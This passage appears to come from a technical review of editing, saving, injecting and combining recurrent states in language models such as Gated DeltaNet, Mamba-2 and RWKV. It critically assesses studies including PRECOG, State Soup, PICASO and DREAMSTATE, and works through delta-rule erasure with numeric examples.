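Young compared the formula with measured changes for 50 learned pieces at four strengths, with 500 prompts each. The median $R^2$ was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The main text reports no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted a scale factor by least squares for each combination of prompt, piece and evaluated token. A factor fitted that often can absorb much of what the formula is supposed to predict, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how well the formula would predict a new case. The fit also held only for the top few tokens,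 and $R^2$ fell to about 0.05 by the fiftieth.

In a fairer test, Young used the formula to choose the edit. For a target word $w$, the best value to write points along $W_O^\top W_w$. In 2,000 trials that wrote such values at single positions, the target's score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time. However, the predicted and measured sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16, and the pooled $R^2$ was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average. The formula can therefore suggest which value to write but not how strongly to write it.

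### Erasing one write

The paper's erasure experiment concerns a single piece, F412, which Young associated with the word "space". Young deleted the write at 150 positions where the piece was active. The log probability of "space" fell by a median of 0.116 nats, making the word about 11% less likely. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.000001), but the median rank of "space" among possible next tokens was 68,485 before the deletion and 77,444 after, so the model was very unlikely to produce it in either case.

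Young picked "space" because its probability fell most, in total, when the writes were deleted, so some drop was likely from the start. Young concludes that the erasure affects only that word, but the experiment did not measure other words, and the 70% rate of changed predictions in the replacement test suggests that deletion affects many of them. In the reverse experiment, Young added F412 at 150 positions where it was not active, at up to four times its usual strength, and found no significant effect.

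### Making the model say a word

In a third experiment, Young wrote the value the formula gave for a target word at three consecutive positions, then let Qwen3.5-0.8B generate 20 tokens, always taking the most likely one. An edit counted as a success if the target appeared anywhere in those tokens. The targets came from four groups, one of which contained words that the unedited model ranked between 100th and 1,000th.

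| Size of each write, relative to the model's own | All targets (1,200 trials) | Targets ranked 100–1,000 (300 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| 1.5 times | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 times | 25.0% | 100% |
| 6 times | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The last figure follows from the pooled one because no target in the other three groups appeared at any strength. Those words started at around rank 17,000 or lower, and the edits raised them by thousands of places, but none reached the top.

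The rise from 33.3% to 100% is weaker evidence than it appears because it rests on few independent cases. The experiment had 30 prompts, five positions and eight targets. If the targets divide evenly among the four groups, the 300 trials cover only two target words per prompt. The unedited model already produced the target words a third of the time, which means many of them suited the text before any edit.

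The decline at six times the normal size fits what happens with other edits to a state. Three writes under similar keys add up, so at that size the state receives the equivalent of about 18 normal writes of one value in three tokens. Young says that such large writes overwhelm the context and degrade the rest of the text. The success measure only records whether the word appeared, so it can't show this. The experiment also didn't test whether the model still remembered the rest of its prompt after a successful edit.

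Young describes this as the first change of behaviour produced by writing to a matrix-valued recurrent state. The earlier state-steering study weakens that claim, because in 2024 Paulo and colleagues changed the output of Mamba and RWKV-v5 by adding steering vectors to their states, and they describe RWKV-v5's state as matrix-valued, with several heads. Young cites their study but groups it with work on residual streams and hidden-state offsets. Both methods add an edit to the recurrent state, though Young computes a rank-one write from the target word and Paulo and colleagues take the difference between whole states. The narrower claim, that Young's is the first sparse autoencoder whose components have the shape of the layer's own write, looks sound.

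### Larger models and other designs

The replacement test failed on Qwen3.5-4B, where the learned pieces beat deletion 48% of the time, about chance. The 4B model is the same kind of hybrid as the 0.8B model and uses the same update rule, so its design can't be the cause. Its dictionary also rebuilt states with lower error than the 0.8B model's dictionary did. Young concludes that rebuilding states well and matching individual writes are different goals, and proposes training directly to match writes.

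The same conflict is sharper in DeltaNet, which has no decay gate. Its registers had a median cosine of 0.997 with the model's own writes, the best match in the study, but they won only 48.3% of the time. Without decay, a single direction accounts for nearly 98% of the variation in the state. Young suggests that the pieces learned this average direction instead of what any particular token wrote. That is plausible, and it is what one would expect from a dictionary trained on accumulated states.

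One edit did affect the 4B model. When Young strengthened pieces that were most active at sentence boundaries during generation, line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens over 40 prompts. At twice that strength, they fell only to 13.4. Strengthening random pieces, which was tested only at the highest strength, gave 19.0. A similar attempt to change how often the model capitalised words had no effect, apparently because no piece separated names from other words.

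In Mamba-2, the swaps worked, but the generation edit had no effect in 3,600 trials, and the logit formula had an $R^2$ of −0.07. Young attributes both failures to Mamba-2's lack of the same gate. This explanation is doubtful. Mamba-2 multiplies each head's whole table by a single number and has no delta-rule term for the formula to drop, so the decay part of the formula is exact. The formula also failed on Qwen3.5-4B, which has the gate.

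Part of the trouble may be that Young treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal and replaces it with a diagonal update. Yang and colleagues write the update as the outer product of a value and a key, as in Gated DeltaNet without the delta rule. *GHOST* (2026), a study of pruning Mamba-2's state, also describes a matrix per head and an outer-product update. If they are right, Young's ranking of designs by the rank of their writes doesn't hold, since Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet both write rank-one matrices.

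### Pieces that change with the random seed

When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starting points, the number of registers and bundles stayed roughly the same, but fewer than 1% of the individual pieces reappeared, and F412 exists in only one dictionary.

Simple algebra shows how this can happen. For any key direction $d$,

$$uc^\top = \tfrac12\,u(c+d)^\top + \tfrac12\,u(c-d)^\top$$

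so a dictionary with the two pieces on the right rebuilds the entry as well as a dictionary with the single piece on the left, and another training run may settle on a different $d$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version. If all the data lie along one direction, infinitely many dictionaries rebuild them perfectly, and two of these can have almost no overlap between their active pieces. The states in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B come fairly close to that condition, because their strongest component is nearly seven times as large as the next.

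The choice of dictionary therefore matters for editing. Subtracting only $\tfrac12 u(c+d)^\top$ from the state leaves half of $u$ stored under $c$. If $d$ is a unit-length key orthogonal to $c$, the state will also return $-\tfrac12 u$ for queries along $d$, where the model had stored nothing.

The pieces that Young examined in detail respond to kinds of text, not to particular facts. One is active on fragments of newly introduced names, another at punctuation next to list numbers. A dictionary with 316 active pieces cannot have a separate piece for every name a user might mention, so subtracting the piece for names would not remove one person's name and keep the others. If a developer knows which token introduced the name, it makes more sense to cancel that token's write and the next few writes, since the short convolution spreads the token's content over them.

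## Saving, loading and combining whole states

Once a recurrent model has read a text, a developer can save its state to a file and load it later instead of having the model read the text again. This is called state injection. RWKV users load trained starting states in the same way, but a saved state needs no training because the model produces it by reading. Loading the state of one text gives the same result as reading that text, but combining the states of several texts usually only approximates reading them all.

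### Why loading a state equals reading the text

Suppose a purely recurrent model has read a context $c$ and now reads a question $q$. At the first token of $q$, the lowest layer computes its output from that token, the recent vectors in its convolution buffer, and its state. These inputs are the same whether the model has just read $c$ or a program has loaded the state and buffer saved at the end of $c$. The lowest layer therefore passes the same output to the second layer, which also starts from its own saved state and buffer, and so on up the network. Each layer also ends the step with the same new state, so the argument repeats for every later token. In a formula,

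$$\mathrm{run}(S_0,\; c\,q) = \mathrm{run}\bigl(\mathrm{run}(S_0, c),\; q\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{run}(S, x)$ stands for the states and buffers of all layers after the model has read $x$ starting from $S$.

The equality holds only if the weights are the same and the file covers every layer, including its convolution buffer, as Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025) note in *PICASO*. The saved text must also come first in the prompt. If an application puts standing instructions before each document, the developer has to save the state after the instructions and the document together, because a state saved from the document alone doesn't match.

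### What else a hybrid needs

In a hybrid model, a program has to restore the attention layers' cache along with the recurrent states. The cache is usually much larger. *Hypic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers are recurrent and hold 1 MiB each, while each attention layer holds 256 MiB after 128,000 tokens. The recurrent states therefore total 30 MiB, and the attention caches about 2.5 GiB.

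A server can shorten an attention cache to almost any earlier point by dropping the later entries. But a recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, so an earlier state is available only if the server saved a copy at exactly that position. Without that copy, according to *HiState* (2026), the server has to process the whole shared text again, even if the attention cache for it is still in memory.

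Saving a copy of the state at every token would take far more space than the attention cache. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) points out that it is also unnecessary, because a model that continues from token $t$ needs only the state at $t$. Servers therefore save states at intervals. By default, the serving program vLLM saves one every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B, according to *FrontierReplay* (2026). In the Mamba-2 hybrid of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one saved state takes at least as much space as the attention cache for about 4,000 tokens. Returning a hybrid to the point just before a particular sentence usually means loading an earlier state and reprocessing the text in between. The same applies to checkpoints saved for deleting a record.

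### PRECOG

In *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models*, Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues (2026) use state injection to speed up retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. They call the mechanism PRECOG (Pre-Computed Context Injection). They work at the chip company BrainChip and have a pending patent application on the mechanism.

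1. Split the document collection into passages.
2. Run the model over each passage from a zero state, and save the final state of all its layers.
3. Compute a short vector of 384 numbers for each passage with a separate embedding model, to use as a search key.
4. When a question arrives, embed it, find the passage with the most similar key, and load that passage's state.
5. Let the model read the question and answer it.

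The model, TENNs-LLM, has 1.2 billion parameters and 24 recurrent layers. Each layer's state consists of 4,096 numbers, so a saved state takes 192 KB at half precision, however long the passage is.

The target device processes 19 tokens per second, as measured on a prototype chip, so reading a 512-token passage takes about 27 seconds. PRECOG instead finds and loads a saved state in about 6 milliseconds. Gopal and colleagues report this as a speedup of about 4,500 times, but that compares only the step PRECOG replaces. The model still has to read the question, so the first word of the answer appears after 585 milliseconds, compared with about 27.5 seconds for ordinary retrieval. The whole wait is therefore about 47 times shorter. The saving would be much smaller on a server that reads thousands of tokens per second.

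Saved states take up much more storage than text. Gopal and colleagues estimate that a passage takes about 1 KB as text and its state is about 200 times larger, so a collection of 10,000 passages needs 1.9 GB instead of about 10 MB. The ratio is smaller for longer passages, because the state has a fixed size.

### Does the exactness hold in practice?

Gopal and colleagues prove that loading a state is equivalent to reading the text, and test this on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph. Ordinary retrieval answered 58.2% of the questions with an exact match, and PRECOG with one loaded state answered 58.0%. Their F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, were 73.6 and 73.4. Without any context, the model scored 35.0.

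PRECOG scored surprisingly close to ordinary retrieval, only two questions lower. Gopal and colleagues attribute this gap to rounding, but the model sampled each word at random from the more likely candidates, so two runs from identical states could easily differ by more than two questions. Ordinary retrieval also received the correct paragraph every time, whereas PRECOG apparently had to find it among 2,067. Its search would have had to choose correctly almost every time to lose only two questions, and Gopal and colleagues don't report how often it did.

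The theorem also does not cover TENNs-LLM's convolution over four tokens. The proof assumes that each update depends on the current token alone, and the saved file holds only the recurrent states. If a program loads the states with empty convolution buffers, the convolution processes the first three tokens of the question as if no text came before them. The error is probably small, and saving the buffers would remove it, but this might make the file much larger. If the convolution runs over the layer's 4,096 inner channels, as in Mamba, the buffers would add 576 KB, three times the size of the states.

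A test on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, conflicts with the theorem more seriously. Loading and reading gave equal F1 scores for passages under 300 tokens. Loading scored 60.0 and reading 63.5 between 600 and 1,200 tokens, and above 2,400 tokens they scored 45.0 and 60.0. Gopal and colleagues attribute the gap to the state forgetting early text, while in-context retrieval "retains positional access to all tokens". But a purely recurrent model that reads the passage in the prompt forgets it at the same rate, as they say elsewhere in the paper. Either the baseline was not the same model, or the saved states were missing something that matters more for long passages. Until someone explains the gap, PRECOG's accuracy on long passages is uncertain, although the theorem is sound when the saved file is complete.

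Gopal and colleagues also loaded the saved states into only some of the layers. Loading only the lowest 12 of the 24 layers gave an F1 of 72.5, nearly as good as loading all of them, so a developer could halve the storage. Loading only the highest 12 gave 65.0, still far above the 35.0 without context. Each half of the layers therefore holds much of the information about a text, so replacing the state in only some layers would leave much of the old text available.

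### Why two states can't simply be added

Many questions need information from several documents, and the exactness theorem doesn't cover this. Let $S(c)$ be the state of one layer after reading text $c$ from zero, and let $A(c)$ be the product of all the matrices $A_t$ that the layer computes while reading it. If the layer reads $c_1$ and then $c_2$, its state is

$$S(c_1c_2) = S(c_1)\,A(c_2) + S(c_2)$$

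The first text's state has to pass through every update of the second. Adding the two saved states leaves out the effect of those updates, $A(c_2)$, so the result is correct only if the second text erases nothing from the first text's state.

Suppose the state is a single number. Text 1 has one token, which halves the state and adds 10. Text 2 has two tokens, and each keeps 90% of the state and adds 1. Starting from a state of zero, text 1 alone gives 10, and text 2 alone gives $0.9 \times 1 + 1 = 1.9$.

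| Method | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Read text 1, then text 2 | 10 × 0.81 + 1.9 = 10 |
| Read text 2, then text 1 | 1.9 × 0.5 + 10 = 10.95 |
| Add the two saved states | 11.9 |
| Average the two saved states | 5.95 |

Reading text 2 shrinks text 1's contribution to the state from 10 to 8.1, and the sum does not account for this. The two reading orders also give different results, so documents with no natural order have no single correct answer.

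The size of the error depends on the decay and the length of the second text. Liu, Wu and colleagues calculated it for RetNet, an older recurrent design with a fixed decay per head. In a head that loses 1/1,024 of its state per token, a second text of 256 tokens would erase 22% of the first text's state, and one of 1,024 tokens would erase 63%. In a head that loses 1/32 per token, a second text of either length would erase practically all of it. A plain sum instead keeps all of the first text's state in both heads. The sum is exact in a design without decay or erasure. *Priming* (2026) describes a layer for hybrid models that behaves this way when its gate is fully open.

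With the delta rule, adding states also brings back outdated information. Suppose text 1 stores "Canada" under the key for a user's country, and text 2 stores "Brazil" under the same key with a write gate of 1. After reading both in order, the layer returns "Brazil". With the sum of the two saved states, it returns both values added together. With the average, it returns half of each, so averaging in a state that contains the right answer doesn't correct a wrong one.

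Saving $A(c)$ together with $S(c)$ and using the formula above fixes the problem for a single layer. $A(c)$ is one number per head in Mamba-2, but in Gated DeltaNet it is a 128 × 128 matrix, as large as the head's state, so saving it doubles the file size.

In a model with many layers, even this is only approximate. When the model processes $c_2$ on its own, the lowest layer computes the right keys, values and gates, except at the first few tokens, where the convolution would have mixed in the end of $c_1$. But its output lacks the influence of $c_1$, so the layers above compute different writes and decays than they would after $c_1$, which is another case of forcing.

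### State soup

In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) tested how well plain averaging of states works in Mamba-2.8B without fine-tuning. They used six simple tasks that the model can learn from examples in its prompt, such as giving antonyms, naming capital cities, and translating English words into French.

They stored ten states per task, each produced by having the model read 32 examples. They then gave the model a few new examples of one task and looked for the stored state closest to the resulting state, comparing states in the middle layer. Two new examples were enough to reliably find a state from the right task.

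The mixing test always used 32 examples, split into groups of different sizes. Averaging the states did not work well when the model read one example at a time, producing 32 separate states. When it read four at a time, the average of the eight states did as well as reading all 32 in one sequence, or slightly better. Averaging a state from a few examples with the closest stored one also improved accuracy, especially with very few examples.

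These tasks are close to the best case for averaging. Each state contains the same rule with different example words, so the average keeps the rule and dilutes the words. Averaging over pairs of texts has a similar effect when developers compute a steering vector. Averaging would not help in the same way if the model needed to remember a particular word from one of the texts.

Pióro and colleagues also tried ordinary text, for which order matters. They split each of 10,000 news passages into three chunks of 100 tokens and measured how well the model predicted the third chunk from different starting states. Correcting for decay with $A(c_2)$, which they call A-decay mixing, worked better than averaging and better than reading only the second chunk. Reading both chunks in order was still best. The gap comes from stacking layers, since the correction is exact in a single layer.

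In another trial, they mixed a state from a text counting up to fourteen with a state from English–French translation examples, and the model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. Of these experiments, this comes closest to arithmetic on states, but it is a single case, they had to weight the two states unequally, and they report no success rate.

### PICASO

A sum corrected for decay still depends on the order of the texts, and search results often have no meaningful order. Liu, Achille and colleagues therefore compute the corrected sum for many orders and average the results. They call this PICASO (Permutation-Invariant Compositional Aggregation of States as Observations). For two texts it gives

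$$S_{\text{PICASO}} = \tfrac12\,S(c_1)\bigl(I + A(c_2)\bigr) + \tfrac12\,S(c_2)\bigl(I + A(c_1)\bigr)$$

In the example above, this is $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 1.81 + \tfrac12 \times 1.9 \times 1.5 = 10.475$, halfway between the results of the two reading orders.

Ten texts have over 3.6 million orders, but there is no need to go through them. In a random order, the number of texts that follow text $k$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n-1$, and each set of that size is equally likely. The weight on $S(c_k)$ is therefore

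$$W_k = \frac1n\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\frac{e_m}{\binom{n-1}{m}}$$

where $e_m$ adds up the product of the decays for every set of $m$ other texts. If the texts erase everything before them, only the term for $m=0$ is left and PICASO becomes a plain average. If they erase nothing, every weight is 1 and it becomes a plain sum. The formula requires that the order of the decays in each product doesn't matter. This is true in Mamba, where the matrices are diagonal, but not in Gated DeltaNet. A cheaper version averages over only the $n$ rotations of one starting order and gave almost the same results.

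Liu, Achille and colleagues tested both versions on Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. On WikiText, the model had to predict the second half of a Wikipedia passage from the first half and 1 to 10 related passages. On MSMARCO, it had to answer search questions using a set of passages, some of them irrelevant. The scores are prediction losses, so lower is better.

| Method | Improvement on WikiText, compared with no added passages | Loss on MSMARCO | Loss on MSMARCO after fine-tuning |
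|---|---|---|---|
| No added passages | – | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Average of states | 8.5% | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| Sum corrected for decay | 9.2% | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| PICASO (rotations) | 10.1% | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| Reading all the passages | 11.1% | 1.42 | 0.65 |

On MSMARCO, the decay correction accounts for most of the improvement over plain averaging, and averaging over orders adds little. On WikiText, averaging over orders adds slightly more than the correction does. PICASO was on average 5.4 times faster than reading the passages.

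For the last column, Liu, Achille and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict answers from states that PICASO had combined. PICASO then did as well as reading the passages. But they also used this fine-tuned model for the reading baseline, and a model fine-tuned on the joined passages might have been a stronger baseline. Some of the gain probably didn't come from combining states, since the loss also fell without any passages.

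Results on another test, a multiple-choice science quiz, don't show which method is better. Accuracy was 38.8% without passages (with a margin of error of 2.2 points), 40.0% when the model read them and 39.9% with PICASO.

As the joined text grew past the length the model was trained on, reading it lost its advantage and became worse than using no passages, while PICASO still helped with 50 passages. A lower prediction loss means that the combined state contains useful information about the passages, but it doesn't show which facts survived.

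### How many states can a model combine?

HotpotQA is a harder test because each question requires specific facts from two paragraphs. Gopal and colleagues tried PRECOG on it, averaging the states of the $k$ best search results and giving more weight to passages closer to the question.

| States averaged | F1 score | Search success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 65% |
| 2 | 54.0 | 82% |
| 3 | 55.5 | 89% |
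| 5 | 53.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 49.0 | 98% |

The paper defines search success as the share of questions for which the search found both paragraphs. That definition can't be right for the first row, since a single passage can't include both. With ten states, the search found the needed paragraphs for almost every question, yet the model did barely better than with one state. Gopal and colleagues blame the less relevant passages that enter the average. The weighting may not have reduced their influence much. If the weights are a softmax of cosine similarities, as the formula suggests, a passage with a similarity of 0.7 counts only 1.35 times as much as one with 0.4. On SQuAD, where one paragraph is enough, averaging three states lowered the F1 score from 73.4 to 71.8.

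Fine-tuning a model to answer from averaged document states improves its accuracy, but accuracy still falls as more documents are averaged. In *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models*, Jafari, Bergen and colleagues (2025) averaged document states in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. Without fine-tuning, the model answered 15.4% of HotpotQA questions exactly when it read the two relevant documents, and 8.7% from their averaged states. After they fine-tuned it on averages of five states, it answered 55.8% with two documents, 47.8% with five and 38.7% with ten.

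They also divided a list of identifiers and values into equal segments, had the model read each segment separately, averaged the states, and asked for the value of one identifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for lists of about 4,000 tokens.

| Segments averaged in fine-tuning | 2 in the test | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 45.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
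| 4 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 71.5 | 15.8 |

A model fine-tuned to read the whole list at once scored 85.8%. Averaging matched this when the number of segments was close to the number used in fine-tuning, and failed almost completely when there were many times more. The average of 32 states contains each value at 1/32 of its original strength, and a model fine-tuned on two segments has only learned to read values at half strength. Adding the states instead of averaging them keeps each value at full strength, but the sum did worse than the average on HotpotQA with ten documents (25.0% compared with 38.7%), so strength is not the only problem.

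Two studies of hybrid models reach opposite conclusions about the decay correction. Liu, Wu and colleagues applied it to the recurrent layers and reread a short stretch at the start of each text to repair the attention cache. Across four hybrid models, answer quality was 1.71 points lower than when the models read everything. In *LinearKV*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the correction is unnecessary and can do harm. They divided long contexts into 512-token chunks and reread about a fifth of the tokens in all cases. In one comparison on Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a hybrid with 36 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, the corrected sum reached 46.6% of full quality, while keeping only the last chunk's state reached 86.8%. On two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, the methods tied.

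Liu, Qi and colleagues also measured how far each combined state was from the one the model would have reached by reading everything. The error was about 1% in the lowest layer, as the formula predicts, but about twice the size of the correct state in one deep layer of Granite. They suggest that errors add up from chunk to chunk in Mamba-2 because its single decay factor can't correct one direction of the state separately, whereas Gated DeltaNet can suppress or overwrite particular directions. They caution that they saw this pattern in only three models. PICASO's good results on a pure Mamba-2 model don't necessarily contradict theirs, because PICASO combined far fewer texts.

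A randomly chosen chunk's state worked as well as the last chunk's. If this holds, the answers must have come mostly from the attention cache and the reread tokens, and the recurrent state contributed little that was specific to any chunk. Correcting that state alone might therefore not change the answers.

### Generating a state with a diffusion model

Xiao (2026), in *DREAMSTATE*, generates a state from a short description instead of having the model read a text. Xiao ran the smallest RWKV-7 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, over many texts and saved its state in one layer after each. Xiao then trained a diffusion model on these states. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, and can afterwards turn pure noise into a new example. The training loss is

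$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi\bigl(\sqrt{\gamma}\,s + \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon,\; \gamma,\; c\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

where $s$ is a saved state written out as a vector, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\gamma$ sets how much of the state remains visible, and $c$ is an embedding of the text. The network $\epsilon_\phi$ has to work out which noise was added. To generate a state, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding of a prompt. To blend two prompts, Xiao mixes their starting noise before this process begins.

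The evidence is thin, consisting of a plot and three sample texts, with no scores. The plot shows that real states from similar prompts, such as those for programmers or those for storytellers, lie close together, but it doesn't show that the generated states resemble real ones. Pióro and colleagues saw the same kind of clustering even for tasks that Mamba couldn't learn, so clusters are weak evidence that a state contains anything the model can use.

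The three samples answer a request for a story about perseverance. Starting from the real state of an unrelated text, the model gave advice about speaking to an audience. With a generated state, it talked about imagination and games but not perseverance. With the blend of two prompts, it began describing a desert as a painting, which Xiao counts as a successful metaphor for perseverance. Xiao doesn't compare any of these with the simplest alternative, a model that reads the prompt itself, which would show whether a generated state is useful. Xiao describes the framework as a way of editing states, but the only edits are changes to the noise from which it generates a new state. No experiment changes one item in an existing state and keeps the rest.

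### Whole texts, not single facts

With any of these methods, a developer can insert or remove nothing smaller than a whole saved text. This is enough for some corrections. If one passage in a PRECOG collection contains a wrong date, the developer can correct the text, run the model over it again, and replace one 192 KB file. The other passages' states don't change, because they remain separate until a question arrives.

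A developer who keeps the separate states can also leave one text out of a combination without rerunning the model. Liu, Achille and colleagues used this to find which passage an answer depended on. They removed each passage in turn and checked which removal hurt the prediction most. On MSMARCO, this identified the relevant passage 73.2% of the time with PICASO, compared with 69.0% when the model reread the remaining passages after each removal.

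Gopal and colleagues propose a memory of past conversations that would allow a similar removal. It groups conversations by theme and keeps a running average for each group, $s \leftarrow (1-\alpha)s + \alpha h$, where $h$ is the state of a new conversation chunk. After $n$ further chunks, an old one contributes exactly $\alpha(1-\alpha)^n h$, so a developer who has kept $h$ can subtract it, as long as the model hasn't started reading from the average. Gopal and colleagues claim that loading this average is equivalent to having read the conversations. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it applies to states produced by reading a text, and the average of several states generally isn't one.

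These methods can't remove a mistake from a state while keeping the rest of it. If a user gives a wrong date halfway through a conversation, loading an earlier state removes the date along with everything the user said after it. Saving a separate state for each sentence would make each state cover less text, but the model would have to combine many more states, and its answers get worse as that number grows.

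## Erasing one association with the delta rule

To remove one wrong date from a state, an editor has to change what the state returns for one key and leave the rest alone. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention do something close to this at every token, because they remove an old value before they add a new one. An outside editor could use the same arithmetic to clear a chosen entry. However, this does not restore the state from before the entry was written, and it changes other entries whose keys overlap with the erased one.

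### The update and its two parts

Suppose a state $S$ returns $Sk$ for a key $k$, and the correct value is $v$. The squared error is $\tfrac12\|Sk-v\|^2$, and its derivative with respect to $S$ is $(Sk-v)k^\top$. A step of size $\beta$ in the direction that reduces the error gives the delta rule:

$$S' = S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top = \underbrace{S\,(I-\beta kk^\top)}_{\text{erase}} + \underbrace{\beta\, v k^\top}_{\text{write}}$$

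The layer reads the old value, subtracts it from the new one, and adds a fraction $\beta$ of the difference under the key. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same step as a swap: the layer removes the old value and writes back a blend of old and new. With $\beta = 0.25$, an old value of 4 and a new value of 8 give a stored value of 5.

To erase without writing anything new, set $v = 0$. The state then returns

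$$S'k = Sk - \beta\,(Sk)(k^\top k) = (1-\beta\|k\|^2)\,Sk$$

which is zero if $\beta = 1$ and the key has length 1. Both conditions matter. With a key of length 0.5, three quarters of the old value stays, and with a key of length 2 the state returns minus three times the old value. Gated DeltaNet layers scale every key to length 1, so only an editor who builds a key by hand has to worry about this. The layers compute $\beta$ with a sigmoid function, whose output stays below 1, so a single token never clears an entry completely. At $\beta = 0.9$ a tenth of the old value survives one erasure and a hundredth survives two.

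One variant of Gated DeltaNet, used in the hardware design in *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), reads the old value before applying the decay. In this variant, $\beta$ must equal the decay gate to erase the old value completely. With a decay gate of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the update keeps 0.9 of the old value but subtracts all of it, so reading the state gives −0.1 times the old value.

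### From Widrow and Hoff to Gated DeltaNet

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the rule in 1960 to train a simple network. The trainer gives the network an input, compares the output with the target, and changes each weight in proportion to the error and the input. In that setting, $S$ is the weight matrix, $k$ is an input, and $\beta$ is a learning rate that the trainer chooses.

In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber used the delta rule to update a linear-attention layer's memory while the model runs. A layer that only adds to its memory can't revise a value, because a second value stored under the same key is added to the first. With the delta rule, each token serves as one training example for the layer's memory, and the layer computes $\beta$ from that token.

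The original DeltaNet had to process text token by token, because each correction depends on what the state returns at that point. In 2024, Songlin Yang and four colleagues found a way to compute many corrections at once, which made it practical to train DeltaNet as a language model. Gated DeltaNet then added a decay gate.

Large models now use the delta rule. Qwen3-Next has Gated DeltaNet layers, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter hybrid in which three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention. In its developers' earlier tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points and scores on educational tasks and information extraction by 2 to 4.

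### Erasing is not undoing

In this example, the state is a single row of two numbers, so each stored value is one number. The state starts at zero, $\beta$ stays at 1, and there is no decay. We store 4 under the key (1, 0), then 5 under (0.6, 0.8).

Before the second write, the state already returns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for the key (0.6, 0.8), because the two keys overlap. The layer therefore adds only 2.6 times the key to reach 5. The table shows this write and two ways of removing the 5.

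| Step | State | Returned for (1, 0) | Returned for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store 4 under (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 |
| Store 5 under (0.6, 0.8) | (5.56, 2.08) | 5.56 | 5 |
| Then erase the key (0.6, 0.8) | (2.56, −1.92) | 2.56 | 0 |
| Or subtract the write, 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 |

Erasing clears the value under the second key but leaves 2.56 under the first, which held 4 before the layer wrote the second fact. Subtracting the layer's actual write instead restores the original state exactly.

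The same thing happens in general. If the state was $S$ before the write, then erasing the key afterwards gives

$$S'(I-kk^\top) = S(I-kk^\top)$$

whatever $v$ and $\beta$ were. The new value has disappeared completely, even if the layer had written only part of it. But everything that $S$ itself returned for that key has disappeared too. The erased state differs from the original by $(Sk)k^\top$, so erasing and undoing agree only if the state returned nothing for the key beforehand.

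To undo a write, an editor needs the difference that the layer stored, $\beta(v - Sk)$, which was 2.6 here. The editor can't compute this number from the record alone, because it also depends on what the state held when the record arrived. An editor who has only the record might subtract 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.56, −1.92), the same state that erasing the association produces.

Which result is better depends on the purpose. To correct a date, erasing the old value and then writing the new one is the right operation, apart from the damage to other keys. To delete a record as if the model had never read it, the editor has to undo the write. The state then returns 2.4 for the deleted key, a value that comes from the first fact and contains no information about the second. An exact zero would be evidence of the deletion, since a state that had never held the record would return 2.4.

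### Interference depends on key overlap

Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026), in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, work out how much a delta-rule update changes the answer to any other query. For a query $x$ and the plain rule above, the change is

$$S'x - Sx = \beta\,(k^\top x)\,(v - Sk)$$

Erasing an association changes the answer to any query by the correction made at the erased key, multiplied by the overlap between that key and the query. A query perpendicular to the key gets the same answer as before. In the example, the erasure lowered the answer at its own key by 5. That key's overlap with (1, 0), the key of the first fact, is 0.6, so the answer for the first fact fell by 3, from 5.56 to 2.56.

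If keys pointed in random directions, two keys of 128 numbers would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.07, so one erasure would barely disturb any single other entry. Real keys probably overlap more. Hatamizadeh and colleagues pass the keys of Gated DeltaNet-2 through SiLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and shrinks most negative ones towards zero, so the keys tend to point in similar directions. If the function set every negative entry to zero, two otherwise random keys would have a cosine of about 0.32. Each erasure at one key would then subtract about a third of the erased value from the answer at the other.

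After an erasure, only a query exactly along the erased key is certain to return zero, and a query that used to retrieve the fact may point only roughly along that key. In the example, the query (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 with the erased key. It returned 2.08 before the erasure and −1.92 after it, although a state that had never stored the second fact would return 0.

### Designs with separate erase controls

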